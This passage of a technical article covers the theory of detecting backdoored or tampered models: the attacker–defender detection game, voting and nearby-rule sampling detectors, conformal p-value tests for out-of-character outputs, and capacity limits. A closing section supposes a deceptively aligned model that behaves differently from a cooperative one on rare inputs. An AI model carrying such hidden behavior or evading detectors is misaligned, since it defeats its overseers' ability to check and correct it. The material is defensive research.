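The vote also shows how much contamination the prediction can tolerate. If 60 of 70 predictors favor refusal, the adversary would have to change at least 25 of them to produce a tie. Each example belongs to only one batch, so replacing any 24 examples would leave the prediction unchanged. Hanneke and colleagues call such a number a certificate. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, since a large majority can still be wrong.

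No learner can do better than order dη. To prove this, Hanneke and colleagues take d inputs that the class can label in every possible way, and make all but one of them rare, with probability η/2 each. The tested input is one of the rare ones with probability (d − 1)η/2. In at least half of those cases, it appears in the record so few times that the adversary can relabel every copy. The labels of the other inputs don't help predict its label, so the learner has to guess. Their lower bound is dη/32, provided this is no more than 1%. The upper bound is more than 1,300 times as large, so the two bounds establish how the error grows with d and η but not its actual size.

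Added examples can increase the error even when they are correctly labeled. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) considers an adversary who looks at n random examples and then adds more, all with the true rule's labels. By adding n examples, the adversary can force the one-inclusion algorithm to an average error of 1/4, even when d = 1. The proof of d/(n + 1) assumed that every input was equally likely to be the new one, which is no longer true after the additions.

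The bound of d/(n + 1), where n counts only the random examples, still holds if the adversary picks the additions without seeing those examples. A company that wants extra examples of unusual requests can therefore keep this bound by choosing them before it looks at its random sample. It could also use a predictor that picks any rule fitting all the examples. Larsen and colleagues proved that this predictor's average error stays of order (d/n) × log(n/d), whatever correctly labeled examples the adversary adds.

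### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues moved the voting method from tampered records to tampered models. They define what a detector has to achieve through a game between an attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker, who knows how the detector works, chooses the source of ordinary inputs and an original model from the function class.
2. A random draw from that source determines the trigger.
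3. The attacker chooses an altered model, also from the class. It is valid if it gives the trigger a different label from the original model's and disagrees with the original on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. A fair coin decides what the defender receives: either the original model with a fresh random input, or the altered model with the trigger.
5. The defender either accepts the pair or flags it. Accepting wins in the first case and flagging wins in the second. The defender also wins if the altered model was not valid.

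The defender has a full description of the model, knows ε, and can collect as many random examples of the model's behavior as needed. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. Because of the coin toss, the probability of losing is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate. A detector that wins 98.5% of the time loses 1.5% of the time, so its false-alarm and miss rates add up to 3%.

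The attacker does not choose the trigger, because if they could, the defender could do no better than guess for some classes. But the attacker can freely choose the altered model, which many real attackers cannot do. Kaneko (2026) points out in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training labels never chooses the function directly.

The order of the first three steps also matters. Suppose every rule in the class produces an insult on exactly one request, and all requests are equally likely. If the attacker could choose the original model after seeing the trigger, they could pick one that insults only on the trigger, and an altered model that insults only on some other random request. The defender would then receive a model that insults on one random request, and an input that gets a polite reply. A clean pair looks exactly the same, so the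 defender could do no better than chance, even though d = 1. In the actual game, the attacker must choose the original model before seeing the trigger, so they can't plan to win by removing an insult from the trigger instead of adding one.

For some classes, the attacker rarely has a valid move. Suppose the original model refuses every request above $50 and the trigger is a $400 request. An altered threshold rule that approves $400 must also approve everything between $50 and $400, which is far too many requests if ε is small. The attacker can succeed only if at most a fraction ε of requests fall between the threshold and the trigger, and the chance of drawing such a trigger is at most about 2ε. A detector that never raised a flag would therefore win with probability at least about 1 − ε.

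Interval rules give the attacker more options. If the original model approves everything, the altered model can refuse a tiny range of amounts around any trigger, so a detector that never raised a flag would miss every trigger.

### Why voting wins the game

The main statistical result of Christiano and colleagues, Theorem 4.1, is that the best achievable probability of winning is 1 − Θ(dε), or one half if that is larger. Here Θ(dε) means a quantity between two constant multiples of dε. Detection is therefore reliable exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. The theorem ignores computing time, and the detector in its proof would be far too slow for rich classes.

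The detector trains on about 1/(5ε) examples labeled by the model it received and uses the one-inclusion algorithm to predict the label of the tested input. It repeats this r times with fresh examples and raises a flag if more than half of the predictions differ from the model's label. ARC calls the approach "distillation plus ensembling" because each predictor is a new model trained on the original model's outputs.

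Let m be the whole number just above 1/(5ε), and let each batch have m − 1 examples. A prediction from uncontaminated examples is then wrong with probability at most d/m.

**False alarms.** If the defender has the original model, all the examples are clean. The expected share of wrong predictions is at most d/m, so, by Markov's inequality, the chance that more than half are wrong is at most 2d/m.

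If the defender has the altered model, a prediction can miss the original label either because the batch is contaminated or because the algorithm errs even with the original model's labels on every example. If at least half of the predictions are wrong, one of these two causes must account for errors in at least a quarter of all predictions.

- Each example is contaminated with probability at most ε, so a batch of m − 1 examples is contaminated with probability at most (m − 1)ε, which is no more than 1/5. The batches are independent. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent quantities can stray from its expected value, puts the chance that a quarter or more are contaminated at no more than exp(−r/200). The defender can make this as small as desired by adding batches.
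- The algorithm errs on clean labels with probability at most d/m. The attacker fixed the original model before the random draw of the trigger, so for that model the trigger is just another random input. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a quarter or more of the predictions are wrong for this reason is at most 4d/m.

More batches reduce the first risk but not necessarily the second. All r predictors are applied to the same tested input, so if that input is hard to predict, most of them may be wrong at once. The proof therefore uses Markov's inequality for the second risk, even though it gives a weaker bound.

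With enough batches, the probability of losing is the average of 2d/m and 4d/m, which is 3d/m. Since m is greater than 1/(5ε), this is less than 15dε.

Suppose d = 10 and ε = 0.0001. Each batch then has 2,000 examples and up to a 20% chance of contamination, and each prediction made from clean labels has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The false-alarm rate is at most 1% and the miss rate at most about 2%, so the detector wins with probability at least about 98.5%. With 2,000 batches, the contamination term is below 1 in 20,000, but the detector needs 4 million labeled examples to test one output. The defender gets each example by running the model, so human labelers aren't needed.

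Without voting, the defender would have to choose one batch size that keeps both risks low. With k examples in a single batch, the probability of losing is at most roughly d/k + kε/2. The second term is half the chance of contamination because only the altered model can be contaminated. The best choice of k reduces this bound to √(2dε). In the example, the best batch has about 447 examples and the bound is 4.5%, three times as high as with voting. This ratio grows as ε shrinks. At ε = 0.000001, the bounds are about 0.45% for the single batch and 0.015% for the vote.

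Christiano and colleagues explain the result by saying that when ε is small compared with 1/d, the attacker has to choose a "strange" function. Relearning from a modest number of examples produces a similar but more "normal" function, which will probably give the original label on the trigger. In the class with at most one insult, the strange function has the exception, and the normal one is "never insult".

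### A limit on every detector

The other half of Theorem 4.1 gives the attacker a strategy that no detector can beat. It uses d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. One of them is common, and each of the other d − 1 has probability ε. The original model labels the common input 0 and labels the rest by independent coin flips. If the trigger is one of the rare inputs, the attacker flips the original model's label on that input alone. The two models then disagree on a random input with probability exactly ε, so the altered model is valid.

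Flipping one of several random labels produces a set of labels that is equally likely. The defender therefore can't distinguish a rare trigger paired with the altered model from a rare input paired with the original one, even with unlimited computation and access to the whole model. Rare inputs come up with probability (d − 1)ε, and the defender can only guess on them, so the chance of winning is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2.

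A refund model could have this weakness if there were nine rare kinds of request, each making up one request in 10,000, and the model's decision on one kind gave no information about its decisions on the other eight. If the altered model reversed its decision on one kind, the new decision would look as natural as the old one. With d = 10 and ε = 0.0001, every detector loses at least 0.045% of the time. The voting detector is guaranteed to lose at most 1.5% of the time, which is about 33 times as high, so the lowest achievable loss rate for this case is between the two.

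If d is 10,000 instead, the attacker's strategy leaves every detector with at most about a 50% chance of winning.

### Sampling a nearby rule

A defender can also get a more normal function without training new predictors. Christiano and colleagues describe a detector that draws one rule at random from those close to the model's own and flags the tested input if the drawn rule gives it a different label than the model does.

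The draw uses a Boltzmann distribution, a form borrowed from physics in which the probability falls exponentially with distance. Let f′ be the rule of the model the defender received, and let D(h, f′) be the share of ordinary inputs on which another rule h disagrees with it. The probability of drawing h is proportional to

P(h) × exp(−m × D(h, f′)),

where P is a prior, meaning a weight for each rule that does not depend on the model. The number m sets how tightly the draws cluster around f′. It acts like a sample size, because exp(−m × D(h, f′)) is approximately the chance that h and f′ agree on m random inputs.

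The method works because the distribution changes little when its center moves from the original model to the altered one. The two models disagree on at most a share ε of inputs, so the move changes each rule's distance from the center by at most ε and its probability of being drawn by a factor of at most exp(2mε). With m = 1/ε, the factor is e², or about 7.4. If rules drawn around the original model rarely mislabel the trigger, rules drawn around the altered model will mislabel it at most 7.4 times as often.

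The class of rules with at most one insult provides a numerical example. Suppose there are a million equally likely requests, all rules have the same prior weight, and the altered model insults only on the trigger. With ε equal to one in a million and m equal to a million, the altered rule has a weight of 1 and "never insult" has a weight of about 0.37. Each of the other 999,999 rules has a weight of about 0.14, because it disagrees with the altered rule on two requests. These rules are individually less likely, but together they outweigh the altered rule by about 135,000 to 1. The detector will therefore almost certainly draw a rule that is polite on the trigger and flag the insult.

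For a general class and a suitable prior, the probability of losing is of order dε × log(1/(dε)). This is worse than the result for voting by a factor of log(1/(dε)), which is about 7 when d = 10 and ε = 0.0001. Christiano and colleagues also proved that this kind of analysis cannot remove the extra factor.

They still consider the approach more promising for real backdoors. It needs only one draw, and the defender could approximate the distribution by randomly changing the model's existing parameters instead of training from scratch. It might also expose a backdoor that was already in the original model, since small changes in the rule at the center have little effect on the draws. The detector by Keenan and colleagues also samples from the space of model parameters.

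The defender can also check the guarantee for a particular model, which is useful because the bound in terms of d covers the worst rule in the class, and many rules are much easier to defend. The defender can estimate how accurate the draws would be around the original model by measuring how often the drawn rules disagree with the model on ordinary inputs. When mε is small, the estimate is close, apart from an added term of about ε.

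### Models that answer at random

All of these guarantees assume that each input has one correct label, which fails for a language model that samples its words. Suppose the refund model approves a borderline request 70% of the time. The best prediction is approval, so a predict-and-compare detector flags the other 30% of decisions, even though they are ordinary. Even with the model's exact frequencies, the false-alarm rate cannot fall below the average share of outputs that get the less common label. The method therefore suits only cases where the model almost always gives the same input the same label.

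Contamination also causes more errors when labels are random. Suppose the model approves one kind of request at random half the time, and a learner sees 10,000 past decisions and predicts whichever outcome was more common. Without tampering, the learner would be wrong half the time. The number of approvals typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an adversary who can change 200 decisions, or 2% of the record, can nearly always reverse the majority. If the adversary also knows the next decision, they can make the learner wrong almost every time.

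Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner has a similar weak point, where a small amount of tampering raises its error to roughly twice that of the best rule in the class. They also gave a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant times the best rule's error, plus a term of order dη.

A learner that makes its own random choices can do better. In the example, it could predict the majority among about 1/η = 50 past decisions picked at random. On average, only one of them has been changed, which is usually not enough to reverse the majority. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to every class with a finite VC dimension. Its learner draws a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the rule's error on the record, much as the Boltzmann method does with distance. The learner's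 excess error, beyond that of the best rule in the class, is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors.

No learner can improve on the square root. Suppose again that there is a single kind of request, which the model approves with probability p. A learner that does well without tampering must nearly always predict refusal when p is about √η below one half, and approval when p is about √η above it. Its chance of predicting approval therefore rises from near 0 to near 1 over a distance of about 2√η, so it must rise by at least the order of √η over some stretch of length about 2η. If the true p is in the middle of that stretch, an adversary who changes a share η of the record can make it look as if p were at either end. The adversary knows the next decision and picks the end that makes the learner more likely to be wrong. With d kinds of request, the adversary can make all the changes to records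 of the kind that is about to come up, which multiplies the effective contamination by d.

The square root makes a large difference when contamination is low. For d = 10 and η = 0.0001, dη is 0.1% and √(dη) is about 3.2%, before constants. To halve the error, a company would have to halve contamination if the labels were fixed, but cut it by three quarters if they were random. A longer record would not fix this, because Chornomaz and colleagues showed that for any learner, some source of examples keeps the excess error at this order for infinitely many record sizes.

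The constants are also much worse. The proven upper limit on the excess error is 36√(dη) × log(e/(dη)), which is above 100% in this example, so it guarantees nothing. It falls below 20% only when dη is about one in ten million or less. The proven lower limit is √(dη)/36, or about 0.09% here, so the true excess error could be far below the upper limit.

Chornomaz and colleagues proved that any guarantee a learner can achieve against an adversary who cannot see its random bits is also achievable against one who can. A company could therefore publish its detector's random seed without weakening the guarantee, as long as it built the learner the way their proof requires.

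These results cover tampering with the record, whereas in the detection game the model itself is altered. Christiano and colleagues' theorem has no version for random labels, but they point to concurrent work by Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan on a related problem in which no rule has to fit the labels perfectly. The defender in that problem only has to replace the suspect output with one that is accurate on average, rather than recover the original model's exact label.

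## Conformal p-values for a single output

A conformal test works better than predict-and-compare when a model answers partly at random, because it compares the output with reference examples that already contain the model's usual variation. Suppose every request is borderline, the model approves 70% of them, and the score is the share of similar requests that got the opposite decision. A refusal scores about 0.7, but about 30% of the reference examples are refusals with the same score, so another refusal is not unusual.

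The test needs no function class, and no single rule has to fit the labels.

### From scores to a flag

The test has four steps.

1. Compute the nonconformity score of each of the n reference examples and of the tested pair.
2. Count the reference scores that are at least as high as the tested one.
3. Add 1 for the tested pair itself and divide by n + 1. The result is the conformal p-value: p = (1 + the number of reference scores at least as high)/(n + 1).
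4. Flag the output if p ≤ α, where α is the highest false-alarm rate the company will accept.

Suppose a company has 99 reference decisions, and the model has just approved a refund of $400. The score again comes from the ten requests closest in amount, now chosen from all 100. The model refused nine of the ten requests closest to $400, so the approval scores 0.9. Two reference examples score at least as high. One is an earlier exception, an approval at $420. The other is a refusal at $55, whose ten nearest neighbors were all approvals for less than $50. The p-value is therefore (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03, and the detector flags the approval if α is 0.05 but not if α is 0.01.

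Conformal methods more often produce prediction sets, which contain every label whose p-value is above α. Flagging an output when p ≤ α is the same as flagging it when its label is outside the prediction set.

### Why false alarms stay within α

If the tested output is ordinary, all n + 1 pairs are exchangeable. The score may depend on the whole collection of pairs, but it must not depend on their order or on which one is new. Under these two conditions, each pair is equally likely to be the new one, whatever the n + 1 scores are.

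Among the pairs that the detector would flag if they were the new one, the pair with the lowest score has a p-value of at most α. This means that at most α(n + 1) of all the scores are as high as its own or higher. Every pair the detector would flag has such a score, so there are at most α(n + 1) of these pairs, and the new pair is one of them with probability at most α. With 100 pairs in total and α = 0.05, for example, the detector would flag at most five.

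Like the proof of the d/(n + 1) bound, this argument treats each pair in turn as the new one. But it counts ranks instead of edges in a graph, so the limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the VC dimension. The limit is the same for a threshold rule and a model with billions of parameters, regardless of how good the score is.

If no two scores are equal, the false-alarm rate is exactly ⌊α(n + 1)⌋/(n + 1), where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. Ties can only lower it. If every pair has the same score, every p-value is 1 and the detector never raises a flag.

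### The smallest possible p-value

The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the tested output scores higher than every reference example. If α is lower than that, the detector never raises a flag. A false-alarm rate of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 reference examples. With 999 examples, the lowest usable rate is one in 1,000, so a company that tests a million ordinary outputs a day could get up to about 1,000 false alarms a day.

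The limit applies however extreme the score is, so an output that scores slightly higher than everything in the record gets the same p-value as one that scores a thousand times higher. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that methods based on an explicit probability model may therefore be more powerful when outliers are rare but extreme. Such methods depend on the probability model being accurate.

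Some versions of the test replace the added 1 with a random number between 0 and 1. This allows p-values below 1/(n + 1), but the test still rarely flags anything when α is far below that value. With 999 examples and α set to one in a million, it would flag even an output stranger than every example only one time in 1,000.

### Full and split conformal

A fitted model can often give a better score than a count of neighbors. The company might train a classifier on its record to estimate the probability of approval for each request. The score would then be one minus the estimated probability of the decision actually made.

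The p-values are invalid if the company trains the classifier on the 99 reference examples and then scores all 100 pairs, because the classifier was trained on the labels of the reference examples but not on that of the new output. A classifier that memorizes its training data would give all 99 a score of zero. Almost any new output would score higher and get a p-value of 1 in 100, so at α = 0.01 nearly every ordinary output would cause a false alarm.

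Full conformal prediction solves this by training the classifier on all 100 pairs, including the new output with the label the model gave it. Training then treats all the pairs alike, so the proof applies. Flagging an output requires only one fit, for the label the model produced, whereas a prediction set requires a fit for every possible label. But the new output influences its own score, so a flexible classifier may fit an odd label well enough that the score no longer looks unusual.

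Split conformal prediction trains the classifier once on one part of the record and computes p-values from the rest, the calibration set. Training uses neither the calibration examples nor the new output, so it does not bias the classifier's scores toward either. Only the calibration examples count toward n. If the company trains on 500 of its 999 examples and calibrates on the other 499, the lowest possible p-value rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500, and the classifier has fewer training examples.

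The company must also choose its score before it sees the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of someone who fits two models and keeps the one with the lower error on the calibration examples. This breaks the guarantee, because the chosen model may suit those examples better than new ones. If the company cannot decide between several scores, it can run a separate test at level α with each and flag an output when at least half of the tests flag it. By Markov's inequality, the false-alarm rate is then at most 2α.

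### Unlucky calibration sets

The limit α, like the bound d/(n + 1), holds on average over records. A calibration set with unusually low scores will make ordinary outputs look strange in every test that uses it.

In split conformal prediction with independent draws and no ties, the actual false-alarm rate has a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The detector flags an output when its score is higher than the ℓth-highest of the n calibration scores. The share of ordinary outputs above that score has the same distribution as the ℓth-smallest of n independent, uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, about one calibration set in eleven gives a false-alarm rate above 8%. With 999 examples, only about one in ten gives a rate above 5.9%.

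The relative error is larger when α is small, because the threshold then depends on only a few high scores. With 999 examples and α = 0.1%, the threshold is the highest calibration score, and about one calibration set in seven gives more than twice the intended false alarm rate.

For a single threshold, making the test slightly stricter is enough. With 999 examples, flagging at p ≤ 0.041 instead of 0.05 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for at least nine in ten calibration sets. Bates and colleagues developed a correction that covers all thresholds at once, so a company can use the corrected p-values in any later procedure. They find numbers b₁, b₂, …, bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest of n random numbers between 0 and 1 is at most b₁, the second smallest is at most b₂, and so on. They then replace each p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ.

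With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, this raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The smallest corrected p-value in one version of their method is about 2 ln(1/δ)/n. With δ = 0.1, a corrected p-value of one in a million would therefore require about 4.6 million examples, instead of the 999,999 needed without the correction.

Full conformal prediction has no comparable guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs are continuous, some scores give a false-alarm rate of 100% for nearly a fraction α of records and few or no false alarms for the rest. They build such a score from the remainder of a sum, much like the construction of bad records for the one-inclusion algorithm. The score is highly artificial, and ordinary scores may behave much better, but the general guarantee of full conformal prediction does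 not rule out records with a 100% false-alarm rate.

### Testing many outputs

Most flags can be wrong even when the false-alarm rate is low. Suppose a company tests 10,000 outputs, ten of which are out of character, and flags every output with p ≤ 0.01. Even if the detector catches all ten, it can also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of flags that are false alarms, counted as zero when there are no flags. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps it below a chosen target q. Given m tested outputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no higher than qk/m, and flags the outputs with those p-values. With 1,000 outputs and a target of 10%, it flags 20 outputs if 20 have p-values of 0.002 or less and no larger k qualifies.

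The smallest possible p-value matters even more here. With 999 reference examples, no p-value is below 0.001, so the procedure in this example flags either no outputs or at least ten. A single out-of-character output among 1,000 ordinary ones would go unflagged, however strange it was. To flag one output alone, the company would need at least m/q − 1 reference examples, which is 9,999 here.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure was designed for independent p-values, but p-values that share a calibration set tend to rise and fall together. Bates and colleagues proved that the procedure remains valid under this kind of positive dependence. They proved the same for Storey's correction, a common refinement that estimates how many of the tested outputs are ordinary and relaxes the threshold accordingly.

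Other procedures fail, including Fisher's method, which multiplies a batch's p-values together and flags the batch if the product is too small. When the batch is three times the size of the calibration set and both are large, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of about 20.5%. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is about 72% or more. Bates and colleagues give a correction for this case.

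They also simulated 100 users, each with 1,000 examples for training and 1,000 for calibration. Each user aimed for a false discovery rate of 10% across 100 test sets of 1,000 points, 10% of which were outliers. Ordinary p-values met the target on average, but too many individual users exceeded it. With the corrected p-values, at least 90% of users stayed within the target, though they found fewer outliers.

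The same comparison on real data, with a target of 20% and Storey's correction, shows that the guarantee implies little about power. Every score came from an isolation forest, a standard anomaly detector. The last two columns give the 90th percentile of the false discovery rate across users.

| Data set | Outliers found, ordinary p-values | Outliers found, corrected p-values | False discovery rate, ordinary | False discovery rate, corrected |
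|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 98.1% | 98.0% | 22.8% | 19.8% |
| Credit card | 67.9% | 61.1% | 22.8% | 20.2% |
| Digits | 41.7% | 9.6% | 26.6% | 17.3% |
| Mammography | 17.6% | 5.9% | 28.6% | 17.0% |
| Cover | 1.2% | 0.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% |
| ALOI | 0% | 0% | 4.8% | 0% |

The correction barely reduces power when the score separates outliers clearly, as on the Shuttle data, but it removes most of the power on the Digits data. On the last two data sets, the detector is nearly useless with or without the correction.

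Testing in batches can recover some of the lost power. On the Mammography data, testing batches of ten found about 60% of the batches that contained outliers, even with a stricter target of 10%. A company might want to combine the steps of one AI agent's session in the same way, but those steps depend on one another, and Fisher's method assumes independence.

### Strange for its label

The limit α also applies to the average rate over all kinds of output, so the rate for a rare kind can be much higher than α, just as prediction error can be low overall but high for a rare kind.

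One remedy is to compare an output only with reference examples of the same kind, as in Mondrian conformal prediction. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that exchangeable pairs remain exchangeable within any group defined in advance, so the proof holds within each group.

A label-conditional p-value uses only the reference examples with the same label as the tested output. Suppose that, in the full record of 999 decisions, the refusal closest to $50 ties with the $400 approval at a score of 1, and all the other scores are lower. The approval's ordinary p-value is then 2 in 1,000. Its score is higher than those of all 800 approvals in the record, so its label-conditional p-value is 1 in 801. With label-conditional p-values, the false-alarm limit holds separately for approvals and refusals.

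This method is unsuitable for catching a behavior that is suspicious because it is new. Suppose the label marks whether a reply contains an insult, and the record contains no insults. The first insult has nothing to be compared with, so its p-value is 1 and the detector cannot flag it. At α = 5%, the record must contain at least 19 insults before a label-conditional test can flag another one.

### Strange for its input

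To test whether an output is strange for its input, the company has to group past requests by input instead. It could compare the $400 approval only with the roughly 30 requests for $350 to $450, all of which the model refused. The $400 approval is the only approval in this group, but its p-value is 1 in 31, or about 3.2%, so a test with α = 1% cannot flag it. Narrower groups make the comparison fairer but leave fewer examples.

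Grouping can still increase power when some inputs produce much more varied outputs than others. Suppose half of all requests are simple and half are disputes, and the score is how far a reply's length is from the usual length for that kind of request. Replies to simple requests are always within 20 words of the usual length, while replies to disputes differ from it by up to 500 words, with every difference equally common. If a reply to a simple request is 200 words too long, its p-value without grouping is about 0.3, because 60% of the replies to disputes score at least as high. Compared only with replies to other simple requests, it has the highest score and therefore the lowest possible p-value.

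Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Testing based on Localized Conformal p-values*, replace fixed groups with weights that favor reference examples near the tested input. The test starts by drawing a random point near the tested input. It gives each reference example, and the tested pair itself, a weight that depends on its distance from that point. The localized p-value is

(W + ξ × w)/(total weight of all n + 1 pairs),

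where W is the total weight of the reference examples that score at least as high as the tested output, w is the weight of the tested pair, and ξ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The random point keeps the comparison fair. If the weights were centered on the tested input, that input would always get the largest weight, which would reveal which pair is new. Before the draw, each of the n + 1 pairs is equally likely to be the new one. After the draw, by Bayes' rule, the probability that a given pair is new is proportional to the chance that its input would have produced that random point. The weights equal those chances, so the p-value measures rank with the correct probabilities, and the overall false-alarm rate is still at most α.

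Suppose the company gives equal weight to every request within $50 of the random point and ignores the rest, leaving 30 reference examples, all refusals with low scores. The $400 approval then has a p-value of ξ/31, so a test with α = 1% flags it 31% of the time. A wider range would include more examples and make a flag more likely. If the range contained only the tested pair, the p-value would be ξ, which is valid but uninformative. If the range included everything, the result would be an ordinary conformal p-value with a random tie-break.

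In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, the variance of ordinary data differed by location, and 10% of the test points had four times the usual variance for their location. As the record grew from 800 to 4,000 examples, the power of the localized test approached 100%. The power of the ordinary test barely rose, because outliers in low-variance locations still looked normal compared with data from other locations.

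The gain was smaller on house sales in King County, Washington. The researchers altered 10% of the prices in a test set of 3,000 and aimed for a false discovery rate of 15%. For one kind of altered price, with a neural network supplying the score, the localized test found 66% of the changes and the ordinary test found 59%. With a random forest, the figures were 87% and 86%. Both scores already accounted for how much prices vary among similar houses, so localization had less to correct.

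When many outputs are tested, localized p-values can lack the positive dependence that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure relies on to limit false discoveries, because each output has its own set of weights. Wu and colleagues restore that limit by computing a separate threshold for each output and then dropping some flags at random.

### Why no test can be exact for every input

The localized test guarantees its false-alarm limit only on average over inputs. For any fixed group of inputs, such as requests for more than $300, the limit holds approximately if the weights are concentrated closely enough around the random point. A better test would keep the false-alarm rate at or below α for each individual input, whatever the source of the data.

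Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no useful test of this kind exists when inputs are continuous, so that no exact value repeats. Their theorem implies that such a test can flag any particular input-output pair with probability at most α, so it has no more power than a detector that ignores the output and flags at random.

For any input x and any output y, however strange, the proof compares the real data source with a second one that is identical except that, with a tiny probability η, it produces the pair (x, y). Under the second source, y is the model's normal output for x, so the test flags the pair with probability at most α. But n examples from the second source look just like n examples from the real one unless the pair appears among them, which has probability at most nη. The test therefore flags the pair with probability at most α + nη under the real source. Since η can be as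 small as we like, this probability is at most α.

The argument also works for text, which is not continuous, if the message is rare enough. If a message makes up one in a billion requests and the record has 999 examples, a test with an exact guarantee for every message can flag any given reply to it with probability at most α plus one in a million. The record almost certainly does not contain that message, so we cannot use it to rule out that the model always insults the customer who sends it. To flag the insult reliably, we must either assume that the model treats this message much as it treats similar ones or accept a guarantee that holds only on average.

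A weaker aim is to limit false alarms to α within every group that makes up at least a share δ of inputs, including groups nobody listed in advance. An ordinary test at level αδ achieves this, because even if all the false alarms fell in one such group, their rate there would be at most α. For α = 5% and groups as small as 1% of inputs, the test must run at 0.05%, which requires at least 1,999 reference examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals with continuous inputs, no method can do much better than applying a stricter level to every input. A company that names its groups beforehand can avoid the stricter level if each group has enough examples of its own.

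## How the guarantees weaken as capacity grows

Predict-and-compare mispredicts an ordinary output with probability at most d/(n + 1), where d is the VC dimension of the rule class and n is the number of reference examples. Threshold rules have a VC dimension of 1 and interval rules have 2, so with 999 reference examples the bounds are 0.1% and 0.2%. For richer classes, the bound reaches 50%, the error rate of a coin flip, at d = 500 and 100% at d = 1,000. A conformal test keeps its false-alarm limit at any capacity, but it can lose its power to detect out-of-character outputs.

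### The VC dimension of a neural network

In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that the largest possible VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers is between c × WL log(W/L) and C × WL log W, where c and C are unspecified constants. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The results cover feed-forward networks, not transformers, the design behind most language models.

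The VC dimension can exceed the number of parameters because one parameter can store many labels. In the proof of the lower bound, the binary digits of a parameter encode labels, and later layers extract the digits. In one version, a network with 1,322 parameters and 53 layers can label a set of 10,000 inputs in every possible way. A thousand of the parameters store ten labels each, and the rest extract them.

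Parameters are stored with limited precision, which gives a cruder limit on the VC dimension d of any architecture, including transformers. With 16 bits per parameter, W parameters have 2^(16W) possible settings. Labeling d inputs in all 2^d ways takes at least 2^d settings, so d is at most 16W. A network with a billion parameters therefore has a VC dimension of at most 16 billion. ARC's rule of thumb, that d is similar to the number of parameters, would make it about one billion.

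### The cost of a billion dimensions

If d is one billion, an error bound of 1% requires about 100 billion reference examples. A company that records a million outputs a day would need 274 years to collect them. Even with two billion examples, the bound is 50%.

The detection game has a similar problem. Christiano and colleagues proved that their voting detector wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, where ε is the largest share of ordinary inputs on which the altered model may differ from the original. If d is one billion, this bound is better than guessing only when ε is below 1 in 30 billion. On a service that handles a billion ordinary inputs a day, the altered model would then differ from the original less than once a month on average. To guarantee a 99% win rate, ε must be at most 1 in 1.5 trillion, and the detector would then train each of its predictors on about 300 billion examples.

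Better proofs could improve these constants only so far, because once ε reaches about 1 in a billion, the attacker's strategy from the other half of the theorem limits every detector to a 50% chance of winning. When ε is between 1 in 30 billion and 1 in a billion, the theorem does not determine whether a detector can beat guessing.

The guarantees weaken because a class with VC dimension d can set the labels of some d inputs independently. Suppose all 1,000 inputs, including the tested one, belong to such a set. The class then contains all 2^1,000 labelings, and each has 1,000 neighbors in the one-inclusion graph. Every edge joins two labelings, so there are 500 edges per labeling. However the edges are directed, some labeling has at least 500 outgoing edges. If that labeling is the true one, the algorithm errs on at least half of the inputs. No other method can do better, because the 999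 known labels fit either label for the last input equally well.

This is a worst case, because a high VC dimension requires only one such set of inputs, and real requests may look nothing like it. The class also contains every rule that some setting of the parameters could produce, including rules no training run would reach. ARC calls the standard VC bound for neural networks "notoriously weak" and points out that if learning works better in practice than the theory guarantees, a detector based on learning will also work better.

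### Whether training would remove a larger disagreement

ARC also argues that ε is probably small enough for detection to be possible. Its argument concerns deceptive alignment, where ordinary training produces the altered model rather than an outside attacker. If ε were large compared with 1/d, the deceptive model would often differ from a cooperative one during training, and training would remove the difference. The argument assumes that the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

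How well this works depends on the number of training examples per parameter. The table shows the chance that a billion-parameter model's training data includes at least one input on which it would differ from the cooperative model.

| Training examples per parameter | ε = 1 in a billion | ε = 1 in 30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 18% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 63% | 3% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 28% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 96% |

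With 100 examples per parameter, training would probably reveal any disagreement rate too high for the voting detector's guarantee to hold. With one example per parameter, both training and the detector could easily miss such a rate.

Developers usually count training data in tokens, which are short pieces of text, but the label in a detection test often describes a whole output. If outputs average 500 tokens, 100 tokens per parameter is only 0.2 outputs per parameter, which is the first row of the table.

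Encountering a disagreement during training also does not necessarily remove it, because a large network might learn the correct answer to that one input as an exception and keep its behavior elsewhere. The argument gives no protection against an attacker who alters a model after training.

### When full conformal prediction never raises a flag

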